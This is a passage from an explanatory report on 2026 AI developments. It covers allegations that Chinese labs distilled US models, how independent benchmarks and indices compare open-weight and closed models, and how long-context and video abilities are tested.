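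After K3 launched in July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of large-scale distillation. Within hours, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot AI had used OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. By 30 September, however, OpenAI had itself accused Moonshot AI of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

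Anthropic has published the most numbers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) collects them from its September report:

| Company | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
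| Zhipu (Z.AI) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The accused firms and the Chinese government reject the charge. Huang said that K3's improvement came from its original architecture, not from copying existing models. DeepSeek wrote in its *Nature* article that V3's training data came from web pages, which contain many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it had not added such answers on purpose. China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound". *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models while also describing distillation as common in both countries. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack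 substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quoted a Chinese industry researcher who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba had not answered a request for comment by the time of their article.

### What the public evidence supports

Ordinary use is unlikely to explain all the exchanges Anthropic counted. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that the exchanges attributed to Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 a day per account, far more than a person could type. But software agents can make hundreds of requests on one coding job, and Chinese programmers also use Claude for work. Only Anthropic can see the logs that would distinguish such work from the activity it alleges, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

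Even a perfect log would show only what a company collected, not what it trained on. When the White House made its accusation in July, some researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. K3 went on sale on 16 July, so the exchanges from May to July could have shaped its last training stages but hardly its pretraining.

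The US government published a fuller case on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies name six companies, call distillation the core of their strategy, and state that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. They describe methods such as shared premium subscriptions and resellers that hide a customer's location, but they don't say how much of any model's ability came from distilled data.

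It also calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because the figure excludes the true cost of the distilled data. The general point is fair, since the figure excludes all data costs. But the agencies' list of sources for V3 and R1 is partly wrong for the training run that the figure covers. The list includes GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out between July and September 2025, after DeepSeek had published V3's cost in December 2024. These models could have helped with later versions of V3, but not with the $5.6 million run. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also on the list, were available in time.

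Even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked K3's release for reducing the returns on advanced models, conceded that distillation alone couldn't account for its performance. The claim that distillation explains most of K3's quality fits the public evidence less well than a weaker claim, that several Chinese developers saved research money by taking large amounts of output from American models. Nobody has published an estimate of how much they saved.

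Anthropic said in October that new safeguards leave distillers with 90% to 99% less data to harvest, according to EconoTimes. This allows a partial test of how much the Chinese companies rely on distillation. If it is the core of their method, their models should fall further behind over the following releases, or their spending on data and reinforcement learning should rise.

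## Independent benchmark comparisons of open and closed models

A low training cost matters little unless the model performs about as well as its rivals. Developers publish their own scores at launch, but several organisations also test models independently. These organisations broadly agree that in 2026 the best open-weight models have been some months behind the best closed ones, but they disagree about how many, mostly because they use different tests and count from different dates.

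### How outside testers score a model

The simplest way to compare models is to test them on a fixed set of tasks. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks for an AI agent to complete at a computer's command line, and an automatic check decides whether each one succeeded. Artificial Analysis runs every task three times and reports the average success rate. Each task is worth about 1.5 percentage points, so a small lead is weak evidence that one model is better. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports 67% for K3.1 Pro and 64% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a difference of about two tasks.

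A composite index combines many such tests into one number. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has nine, in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The largest weights are 15%. One of the tests at that weight is AA-Briefcase, in which agents work through business projects with thousands of files and other AI models judge the results. Kimi K3's rating on it is 1,496, which the index converts to a share and then to points:

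- (1,496 − 500) ÷ 2,000 = 49.8%
- 49.8% × 15 = 7.5 points out of a possible 15

The index consists mainly of English text. Some of the tests include images for models that accept them, but a high score is weak evidence of how well a model handles images and no evidence of how well it handles video.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines benchmarks differently in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates an ability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a steepness α for each benchmark, so that the formula

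expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

fits all the known results as closely as possible. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability. Epoch AI can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models took both.

Arena, formerly LMArena, relies on votes. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena turns millions of these votes into ratings like those of chess players, in which only the difference between two ratings matters:

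expected share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

Some automated tests use the same scale. On GDPval-AA v2, which covers professional work, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Claude Fable 5 at 1,760 in July and K3 at 1,668. With a 92-point lead, Fable 5 should win about 63 of 100 comparisons. Votes capture qualities that automatic checks miss, such as whether a web page looks good, but voters may reward a confident tone or a long answer that is wrong.

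### One model, several scores

K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in July, but only 44 after Artificial Analysis made the index harder. On the new scale, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro took the lead among open-weight models in September with 46, as Franzen (2026) reported in *'Better than DeepSeek'*.

The same thing happened to other models. The scores for April come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

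| Model | April (v4.0) | July (v4.1) | September–October (v4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 44 | — |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 44 | — |
| Kimi K3 | — | 57 | 44 |
| Claude Fable 5 | — | 60 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | — | 59 | 47 |

More than half of K3's drop came from version 4.3 replacing Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0 at the same 10% weight. Artificial Analysis measured K3 at 85.0% on the old test and 12.6% on the new one, which lowers its index score by 7.2 points.

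A new benchmark version can change the gap between two models, so subtracting scores from the same version doesn't fully solve the problem. K3 was 3 points behind Fable 5 in July and 6 points behind in the autumn, though neither model had changed. An easy test hides differences between the strongest models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists K3 at 88.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8, using scores mostly from developers' own tests. On version 4.0, Artificial Analysis measured Sol at 39.9%, more than three times K3's score.

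Artificial Analysis has good reason to keep changing the tests, because a test no longer helps anyone choose between leading models when most of them get nearly everything right. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0 lowered the top scores from 73 to 50 or below for this reason. These changes soon make headline scores out of date, and even a small revision can matter. K3's GDPval-AA rating fell from 1,668 in July to 1,534 in October, after Artificial Analysis had tied the scale to a different reference model.

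### The leading models since April

The table shows the highest-scoring open-weight and closed models at five dates. It counts K3 and K3.1 Pro as open-weight from the day Moonshot AI began selling access to them, as most headlines did.

| Date in 2026 | Version | Open-weight | Closed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 4.0 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, 54 | GPT-5.5, 60 | 6 |
| 17 July | 4.1 | Kimi K3, 57 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 3 |
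| 21 September | 4.3 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 46 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 | 7 |
| 23 October | 4.3.2 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 3 |
| November | 5.0 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 to 47 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | 18 to 19 |

For ten days after the July score, nobody outside Moonshot AI could download K3. During that time, the best model with published weights was Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which scored 51, so the gap between open and closed models was 9 points, not 3.

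K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index in October. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that this put it ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53, and that no model with open or promised weights had come so close to the top before. K3.1 Pro lost its lead over those three in version 5.0 of the index, which gave 15% of the weight to Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific computing. Moonshot AI's own figures give K3.1 Pro 38.1 on that test, against 68.1 for GPT-6 Astra and 63.3 for Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis also dropped GDPval-AA, where K3.1 Pro had been within 20 points of the leader.

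EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts the model 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. K3.1 Pro scores 46 to 47, which implies a leading score of about 58. That was Opus 5.5's score on the old version of the benchmark, so the gap may come from subtracting K3.1 Pro's score on the new version from Opus 5.5's on the old one. The implied leading score doesn't match Fable 5.2's 65.

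Muse Spark Open is harder to place because most of the published comparisons are Meta's. Meta called it the "most capable US open-weight model" on 15 October, the same day that Artificial Analysis gave that title to Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which scored 26. Meta may still have been right, since Muse Spark Open had only just come out. Muse Spark 1.3, a closed model one version newer than the one Meta opened, had scored 48 in September, and the open model would probably score somewhat lower on the same version of the benchmark. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists Ergo as the leading US open-weight model.

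### From points to days

A difference of 7 points is hard to interpret, so people usually convert it into time. The capability gap is the number of months, or days, between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Raschka calculates it as follows:

1. Take an open-weight model's score and the day its weights came out.
2. Find the first day on which a closed model available to the public had at least that score.
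3. Count the days in between.

He uses Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, a separate scale for comparing models over time. K3.1 Pro has 337 on it, a level that Fable 5.1 had reached by 1 September. The gap then depends on the end date:

| End date | Capability gap |
|---|---|
| 23 October, when Moonshot AI began selling access | 52 days |
| 4 November, when it published the weights | 64 days |
| 3 December, when Raschka made the comparison | 93 days |

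All three numbers are correct, but they measure different lags. A customer who only wants to use K3.1 Pro through a paid service waited 52 days after Fable 5.1. A bank that needs its own copy waited 64 days. The third number is the relevant one for a government official who wants to know how far behind the best downloadable model is today, and it increases by one each day until someone releases a better one.

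Gaps at launch are therefore smaller than the typical gap. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro's weights followed 100 days later. If no better open-weight model had appeared between them, the gap would have grown to 195 days before dropping to 64, and would have averaged 145 days between the two releases. MiMo-V2.6-Pro and other open-weight models probably kept the real average lower.

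The launch figures do not show the gap narrowing steadily either. Raschka finds a lag of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, both text-only models. Ergo was 175 days behind Fable 5, so the best American open-weight model was about three months further behind than the best Chinese one. All these figures compare public products, and Raschka notes that a company may have reached the same score earlier with an unreleased model.

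### How the benchmark changes the gap

On the Intelligence Index, K3.1 Pro had already overtaken Fable 5.1 in October, by 55 to 53. The first closed model to reach 55 must have come out after Fable 5.1, so the gap on that index was shorter than the one on the Progress Index. Single tests vary much more. Franzen gives Artificial Analysis' figures for K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5:

- business software workflows: 73% against 70%
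- questions about long PDF documents: 31% against 26%
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions: 52% against 61%
- physics research problems: 25% against 32%

An open-weight model would lead on an index made of the first two but be well behind on one made of the last two.

Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, shows that a trend from one index can be badly misleading. In June, Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, extended the recent trend on the Intelligence Index, which put the gap between open and closed models at zero on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date. When Dborin repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks, the average gap stayed almost flat at just under five months. He pointed out that a large part of models' total improvement had come in coding, so an index that gives coding a lot of weight can show a shrinking gap while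 other abilities lag.

Keeping one good set of tests is also a mistake, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, because every benchmark suits models of a particular era. Nearly every model now gets full marks on a test from 2024, so the gap between open and closed models disappears. The gap would also have disappeared if the models of 2024 had taken a test from late 2026, because they would all have scored near zero.

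### Two estimates of four months

The figure that appears most often in the press is four months. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated 4.4 months in September from the data of METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. METR expresses length as the time a skilled person would need, and a model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Mozilla found that the horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. A lead of 4.4 months then means that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long:

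2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

If the best closed model has a horizon of 12 hours, the best open-weight one has a horizon of about 7.

Mozilla also found that open-weight models double their horizon faster than closed models do, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. Like Dborin's line, this is an extrapolation, and there is little reason to trust it more. Mozilla calls its calculation simplified. Its example of a closed model is Claude Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of about 12 hours and was already out of date in April.

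According to Mozilla, Epoch AI's general estimate is an average gap of 8 ECI points, or about four months, between open and closed models. The two results partly support each other because they rest on different measurements. The gap varies, however. On 1 September it was only 5 points, which would be about two and a half months at the same ratio.

Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.7 Code, released in June, a score of 150.1, with an error range of 147.2 to 156.3. Because that range is about 9 points wide, the true difference between two models that score 5 points apart could be considerably larger or smaller.

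Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. That is a reason to check the report's estimate, but Raschka's and Dborin's results are similar. The general gap in 2026 is roughly two to five months, and it is near the lower end in the days after a big release. The gap can be wider in particular fields. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a gap of more than half a year in cybersecurity.

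### What a developer's table can hide

The easiest way for a developer to make a model look good without inventing numbers is to compare it with an older rival. This can also happen by accident, because releases come close together. Meta compared Muse Spark Open with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on the same day that Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. MiMo-V2.6-Pro beat xAI's Grok 4.6 by two points at launch but only tied with Grok 4.7, which was released that day.

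Developers can also give their own model more time to reason or better tools than competing models. Most current models have several effort levels and write many more tokens at the higher ones. K3 at low effort scores 17 on the current Intelligence Index, below the median of 23 for large open-weight models, although at full effort it led them all in July. A fair table lists each model's effort level and agent software. Different agent software probably explains why Artificial Analysis, using a standard program, measured K3 about three points below Moonshot AI's own figure on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

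As Franzen points out, Moonshot AI's results for K3.1 Pro combined its own tests with scores reported by others, and the set-ups differed. The company listed K3.1 Pro at 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. That difference is half a task, far too small to show which model is better. To its credit, the company also published tests on which K3.1 Pro lost badly. Its claim of a rise from 55.95% to 61.2% on Kimi Code Bench 3.0 deserves less weight because the benchmark is internal.

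### Test questions in the training data

Contamination happens when a model's training data includes the test questions or close copies of them. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because developers collect text from much of the web, where people post and discuss public benchmarks. A contaminated model can repeat an answer it could not have worked out.

The usual defence against gaming is to keep questions secret. Artificial Analysis doubled the share of its index with private questions or answers to 40% in September, explicitly to make gaming harder, and raised it to 45% with version 4.3. Comparing a model's progress on public and private tests can reveal gaming. Between K3 and K3.1 Pro, released just over three months apart, the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 13% to 67%, a jump that raises suspicion because the benchmark's tasks are public. The score on AutomationBench-AA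 also rose, from 58% to 73%, and memorised answers can't explain that increase because its 657 tasks are private.

The most likely explanation is that Moonshot AI trained K3.1 Pro intensively on this kind of work. The model improved much less on other tests, by 5 points on Humanity's Last Exam and by 2 points each on physics problems and scientific programming. Training for a type of task is legitimate and benefits customers with similar tasks, but it makes a benchmark a worse guide to performance on other tasks.

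Outsiders can't check the questions in a secret test for errors, so they have to trust the tester. The questions are also not fully secret when the tester uses the model through the developer's service, because they pass through the developer's servers.

### Llama 4 Maverick and Arena

The best-known case of a developer submitting a special version for ranking is Meta's open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick. Meta released the model in April 2025 and announced an Arena rating of 1417, which put it in second place. Meta said in the small print that this score belonged to an "experimental chat version". People who downloaded Maverick soon noticed that it behaved differently from the version on Arena, which wrote long, cheerful answers full of emojis. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons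 so that people could judge for themselves, changed its rules, and added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went beyond one model. They found that Arena let some companies test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before the Llama 4 release. Publishing only the best result can raise a rating even when no version is better than the others. For example, if a company submits 27 equally good versions and luck in the votes typically moves each rating up or down by 8 points, the highest rating will be about 16 points too high on average.

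Singh and colleagues also found that closed developers received far more of Arena's data. They estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. The data is valuable because a developer can train on the kinds of requests Arena's visitors make. In one experiment, adding a large share of Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related automated test, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

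Arena rejected much of this, replying that all developers could test unreleased models, that such tests help them learn what people like, and that the paper understated the share of open models. It also objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of questions, so the experiment didn't show a gain in human votes. The last objection is reasonable, but the experiment still shows that knowing the style of the requests helps a lot. Fresh votes after a release remove the part of a high rating that comes from luck, but not the advantage of having chosen the version that pleases voters most, which is a problem for anyone who reads the rating as a measure of general ability.

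Arena has since added more specialised rankings. According to Mozilla, K3 entered Arena's ranking for website code in first place, with 1,679 points from blind votes by developers. These voters compare web pages that the models built, so an appealing conversational style should help less.

When Moonshot AI released K3.1 Pro in October 2026, posts on the social network X alleged that influencers were being paid to promote it, Franzen reported. Even if the allegation is true, it does not affect the 55 points, because Artificial Analysis ran those tests itself. It does reduce the value of enthusiastic posts in the first days after a launch, which many people read before any independent results exist.

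### Rerunning a test

The Maverick episode became public because anyone could download the released model and compare it with the one on Arena. If the model had been closed, outsiders could have tested it only through Meta's service, where Meta could have changed it at any time. Published weights stay the same, so a second tester can check a surprising score using identical files and find out whether the model, the set-up or luck produced it.

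Access to the weights also helps testers prevent and detect contamination. A tester can run the model on her own machines, so private questions never reach the developer. She can also compare the probability the model assigns to the exact wording of a public test question with the probability it assigns to a paraphrase. If the original scores much higher, it was probably in the training data. Few closed services provide enough information for this comparison.

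A tester who rents an open-weight model from a host has to make sure that the host runs the weights unchanged. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis launched its Endpoint Accuracy Index, which measures how much of a model's accuracy each host preserves, and in November it added Muse Spark Open. K3 is available from 11 hosts, so a poor result from one of them may be due more to the host than to K3.

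Mozilla notes that Artificial Analysis scores Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "with fallbacks", which means that each score measures a whole service rather than a single model. If Anthropic or OpenAI changes or withdraws that service, nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement that an open-weight model is supposed to have matched.

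## Testing million-token context and video understanding

General indices hardly test the two features that developers of these models advertise most, the million-token context window and video. Anyone can check that a model accepts a million tokens by sending a long file and seeing whether the software processes it without an error. It takes much more work to check whether the model uses those tokens well, which requires answering about as accurately as it would from a short text with the same facts. Nobody seems to have published the results of such a check for some of the best-known open-weight models.

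Advertised context windows have grown from 512 tokens for the first transformer in 2017 to a million for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024 and two million for xAI's Grok 4.20 in February 2026 (*The Cognitive Divergence*, 2026). In September 2026, Laurent's *Kimi K3 Long-Context Evaluation* found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI all offered windows of about a million tokens, so window size no longer helps a customer choose between them.

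### Effective context length

The effective context length is a more useful number. It is the longest input at which a model's accuracy stays above a stated threshold, so it depends on both the test and the threshold. Suppose a model answers 96% of questions correctly with 8,000 tokens of input, 92% with 128,000, 86% with 512,000 and 71% with a million. Its effective length is 128,000 tokens if the threshold is 90%, 512,000 if it is 85%, and a million if it is 70%.

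RULER, a test that Nvidia researchers published in 2024, uses a fixed threshold of 85.6%, an older model's score on short inputs. NoLiMa, from 2025, sets the threshold at 85% of each model's own score on short inputs. A relative threshold isolates the effect of length, but it sets a low bar for weak models, because one that scores 60% on short texts needs only 51% on long ones.

### Finding what a tester has hidden

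The simplest test is the needle in a haystack. The tester hides a sentence such as "the greenhouse code is 4417" in a long unrelated text, asks for the code, and repeats this at different depths and text lengths. If the model fails, it clearly can't reach part of its input. Success is weak evidence, because the question shares words with the hidden sentence, so a text editor's search function could find it too.

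Meta relied on this test in April 2025, when it announced a 10-million-token context window for Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight multimodal model. It published results in which the model found hidden sentences, along with figures on how well it predicted very long stretches of code. But Meta had trained Scout on inputs of at most 256,000 tokens, about a fortieth of the advertised window, and hoped that the model's ability would extend to longer inputs.

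RULER is a harder test, with some tasks that ask for several hidden values at once and others that require the model to follow a chain (A is 12345, B equals A, C equals B) or find the most frequent words in the input. This exposes models that find one fact and miss the rest. Software generates the tasks, so a tester can make new ones of any length, but the text is artificial and strong models now get nearly everything right. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) measured recall with parts of RULER and a similar test. The better open-weight models scored above 90% with 128,000 tokens, and the leading closed models came close to the maximum score with 512,000.

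OpenAI's MRCR uses hidden passages that resemble each other. In a long conversation, the user asks for nearly the same thing several times, for example a poem about tapirs, and at the end tells the model to reproduce the third one. The model has to find the similar passages and keep track of their order. According to Laurent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored almost 100% with four similar passages but 77% with eight, on inputs of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. An MRCR score means little unless the developer states the number of passages. MRCR also doesn't test whether a model reasons well about what it finds, since the correct answer appears word for word in the conversation.

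NoLiMa removes the words shared by the question and the relevant passage. The text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model must know that the opera house is in Dresden and connect the passage to the question across thousands of tokens. A baseline on short texts helps show whether a model fails because it lacks the knowledge or because the text is long. NoLiMa put Llama 4 Scout's effective length at about 1,000 tokens, a ten-thousandth of the advertised window. Scout could still look up exact phrases in much longer texts, but people who ask questions about a document rarely use its exact wording.

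NoLiMa's published results mostly stop at 32,000 tokens. Researchers still use it to compare training methods, as in *Where Does Long-Context Supervision Actually Go?* (2026), but results for the large 2026 models are hard to find. Such results would be useful for evaluating models with sparse attention. In the design that *DeepSeek V4* describes, for example, an indexer selects which earlier parts of the input the model reads, and it could plausibly miss a passage that shares no words with the question.

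### Long documents with images

MMLongBench-Doc tests reading rather than searching, using about 130 PDF documents of roughly 50 pages each, with charts, tables and photographs. About a third of the questions need evidence from several pages. About a fifth have no answer in the document, which catches models that invent one. A separate test, MMLongBench, runs mixed image and text tasks at five standard lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, so a tester can use it to calculate a model's effective context length. Neither test comes near a million tokens. When a model answers wrongly, the tester can't tell whether it missed the page or misread the chart without repeating the question with only the right page.

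Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) reports that the small open-weight model it describes scored 57.5 on MMLongBench-Doc, compared with 53.6 for Alibaba's closed Qwen3.5-Omni Flash. With reasoning switched off, Nvidia's model scored 46.1, so a good part of the difficulty lies in reasoning about the document after reading it.

Moonshot AI tested K3 on OfficeQA Pro, a more demanding test that supplies a whole collection of PDFs as images with no machine-readable text. The company reports scores of 63.3 for K3, 63.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 69.9 for Claude Fable 5. The models run as agents that can open files one at a time, so a model can score well without holding the whole collection in its context window.

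### What the 2026 models score

*DeepSeek V4* has the most direct comparison at a million tokens, although V4 Pro is a text-only model and DeepSeek ran the tests itself. It used MRCR and CorpusQA, whose questions require analysing a large collection of documents. *TokenCast* (2026), a study of how many tokens agents use, includes results for LongBench v2, a multiple-choice test on long texts. The ranges in the table come from running the models in two agent programs.

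| Test | Input | Open-weight model | Closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR | 1 million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 83.5 | Claude Opus 4.6, 92.9; Gemini 3.1 Pro, 76.3 | *DeepSeek V4* |
| CorpusQA | 1 million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 62.0 | Claude Opus 4.6, 71.7; Gemini 3.1 Pro, 53.8 | *DeepSeek V4* |
| LongBench v2 | varies | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 52.5–60.6 | Claude Opus 4.6, 66.9–75.0; GPT-5.4, 58.1–58.8 | *TokenCast* |
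| AA-LCR | about 100,000 tokens | Kimi K3, 74.7 | GPT-5.5, 74.3; GPT-5.6 Sol, 73.7; Claude Fable 5, 70.0 | Moonshot AI |

V4 Pro scores between the two closed models on both million-token tests, a big change from a few months earlier. In January, *CorpusQA* (2026) reported scores at a million tokens of 50.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11.6 for the open-weight MiniMax-M1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2 at 128,000 tokens, so it kept only 63% of that score at a million. By NoLiMa's 85% rule, its effective length on this test was well under a million tokens.

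V4 Pro's MRCR score is flat up to 128,000 tokens and declines after that. Its scores also fall when it doesn't reason before answering, from 83.5 to 44.7 on MRCR and from 62.0 to 35.6 on CorpusQA. A customer who turns reasoning off to save time gets the same context window, but its effective length is much shorter.

Scores also depend on the agent program. On LongBench v2, V4 Pro beat GPT-5.4 by about two points in one program and lost by about six in the other, where it used twice as many tokens.

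The evidence for K3 is thinner. In September, Laurent looked for RULER, MRCR, LongBench and needle-in-a-haystack results for K3, from Moonshot AI or anyone else, and found none. Moonshot AI says it trained K3 on artificial tasks that a model can solve only by using information scattered across a full million tokens. This is a sensible way to train long-context ability, but it doesn't measure it. The only independent result is on AA-LCR, which Artificial Analysis runs and Moonshot AI quotes. In its original form, AA-LCR has 100 questions on document sets of about 100,000 tokens. If K3 was tested on that version, its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is about one question, at a tenth of the advertised context length. Smaller open-weight models do worse. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that its mid-sized models trail the closed GPT-5.6 Luna on AA-LCR and describes a persistent gap in long-context reasoning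 at that size.

K3 doesn't always benefit from using its full million-token window. On BrowseComp, a web research test, Moonshot AI measured a score of 90.4 when K3 kept everything in the window and 91.2 when the software condensed earlier material after 300,000 tokens. The difference is small, but customers who can get the same result with about a third of the window have little reason to pay for more.

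### Keeping track and learning patterns

All models have more trouble when the answer isn't written anywhere in the input. Yen and colleagues tested 30 open and closed models on two further abilities. One is state tracking, such as following balls hidden under cups through thousands of swaps. The other is pattern learning, such as predicting a chess player's next move from a long record of games.

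As context grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, some models lost up to 80% of their score on these tasks, while recall hardly fell. At 128,000 tokens, the best open-weight models did about as well as simple baseline strategies, or worse. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and other closed models had similar trouble at 512,000 tokens on the cups task and on two tasks with coins and market orders. Scores also fell on pattern learning, which should get easier with length because the model sees more examples.

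These results are somewhat worse than an ordinary user would get, because Yen and colleagues told the models not to write code and gave them about 16,000 tokens for reasoning, which many used up without finishing. An agent that can run a ten-line program would track the cups perfectly. But many long documents, such as a contract with 30 amendments, require the same kind of tracking and can't easily be handled by a program. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found a similar pattern at 128,000 tokens and above. Closed models and some open ones did well on the basic versions of its tasks, but the scores of all of them dropped sharply as the tasks got harder, and input length was no longer the main obstacle.

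### How much video fits

Video fills a window quickly. The longest video that fits is

length in seconds = window ÷ (frames per second × tokens per frame)

At one frame a second:

- with 256 tokens a frame: 1,000,000 ÷ 256 ≈ 3,906 seconds, or about 65 minutes
- with 64 tokens a frame: 1,000,000 ÷ 64 = 15,625 seconds, or about 4.3 hours

Sound, the question and the model's reasoning all take up some of this space. Nvidia's model uses 12.5 tokens for each second of audio, which alone would reduce the 65 minutes to 62.

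Developers can therefore advertise hours of video by lowering either the frame rate or the number of tokens per frame. Nvidia's model needs about 141,000 tokens for 512 frames without compression (275 per frame) and about 42,000 with it (82 per frame). At one frame per second, its window of 262,144 tokens holds 16 minutes of video without compression and 53 minutes with it. However, Nvidia trained the model on at most 256 frames per video, which is about four minutes at that rate. A 53-minute video would fit in the window but would have far more frames than any video the model was trained on.

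### What low frame rates and compression lose

If a model samples one frame every T seconds, the chance that a frame captures an event lasting d seconds is d ÷ T, as long as d is shorter than T. Many tests use 64 frames per video. For a 10.4-minute video, that is one frame every 9.75 seconds, which gives about a 21% chance of capturing a two-second event. With 512 frames, the interval falls to 1.2 seconds, so at least one frame always captures the event.

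*Video-MME-v2* (2026), a benchmark whose videos average 10.4 minutes, tested several of Alibaba's open-weight models with 64 frames and with 512. The largest, Qwen3.5-397B, rose from 30.6 to 39.1 with the extra frames. Two smaller models in the family, with 122 and 35 billion parameters, accepted the extra frames but scored slightly worse, falling from 26.7 to 25.1 and from 25.8 to 23.9. An alternative is to vary the number of frames by question, using more where they help. *FrameRouter* (2026) has the model read the question first and then gives it 48, 64 or 96 frames, with the average held at 64.

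Compression loses other things. Moonshot AI's earlier model K2.5 averages frames in groups of four, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), so four times as much video fits in the window. But a caption that appears in only one of the four frames has a quarter of the weight in the average. Nvidia first merges pairs of frames and can then drop the tokens that change least from one pair to the next. It measured what happens as it drops more of them (with 256 frames and reasoning off):

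| Share of tokens dropped | LongVideoBench | Video-MME | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 67.2 | 70.7 | 66.6 |
| 50% | 66.6 | 70.7 | 66.3 |
| 70% | 65.4 | 70.3 | 65.8 |
| 90% | 61.0 | 68.3 | 63.5 |
| 95% | 57.9 | 66.3 | 61.4 |

Removing half the tokens barely lowers scores, and the significant losses start somewhere above 70%. At 95% removal, scores fall by 9.3 points on LongVideoBench but only 4.4 on Video-MME. LongVideoBench's questions are about particular moments in videos of up to an hour, so missing details affect its scores more. A developer who reported only Video-MME would show about half the loss measured on LongVideoBench.

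The best method also depends on the question. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) compares ordinary frames with a method that uses its tokens on the parts of a video that change most. With the same number of tokens, the selective method scored 9.7 points higher at locating individual jumps in a video with many jumps. Ordinary frames were better for small, still details, such as a sign in the background.

### Video benchmarks and the blind control

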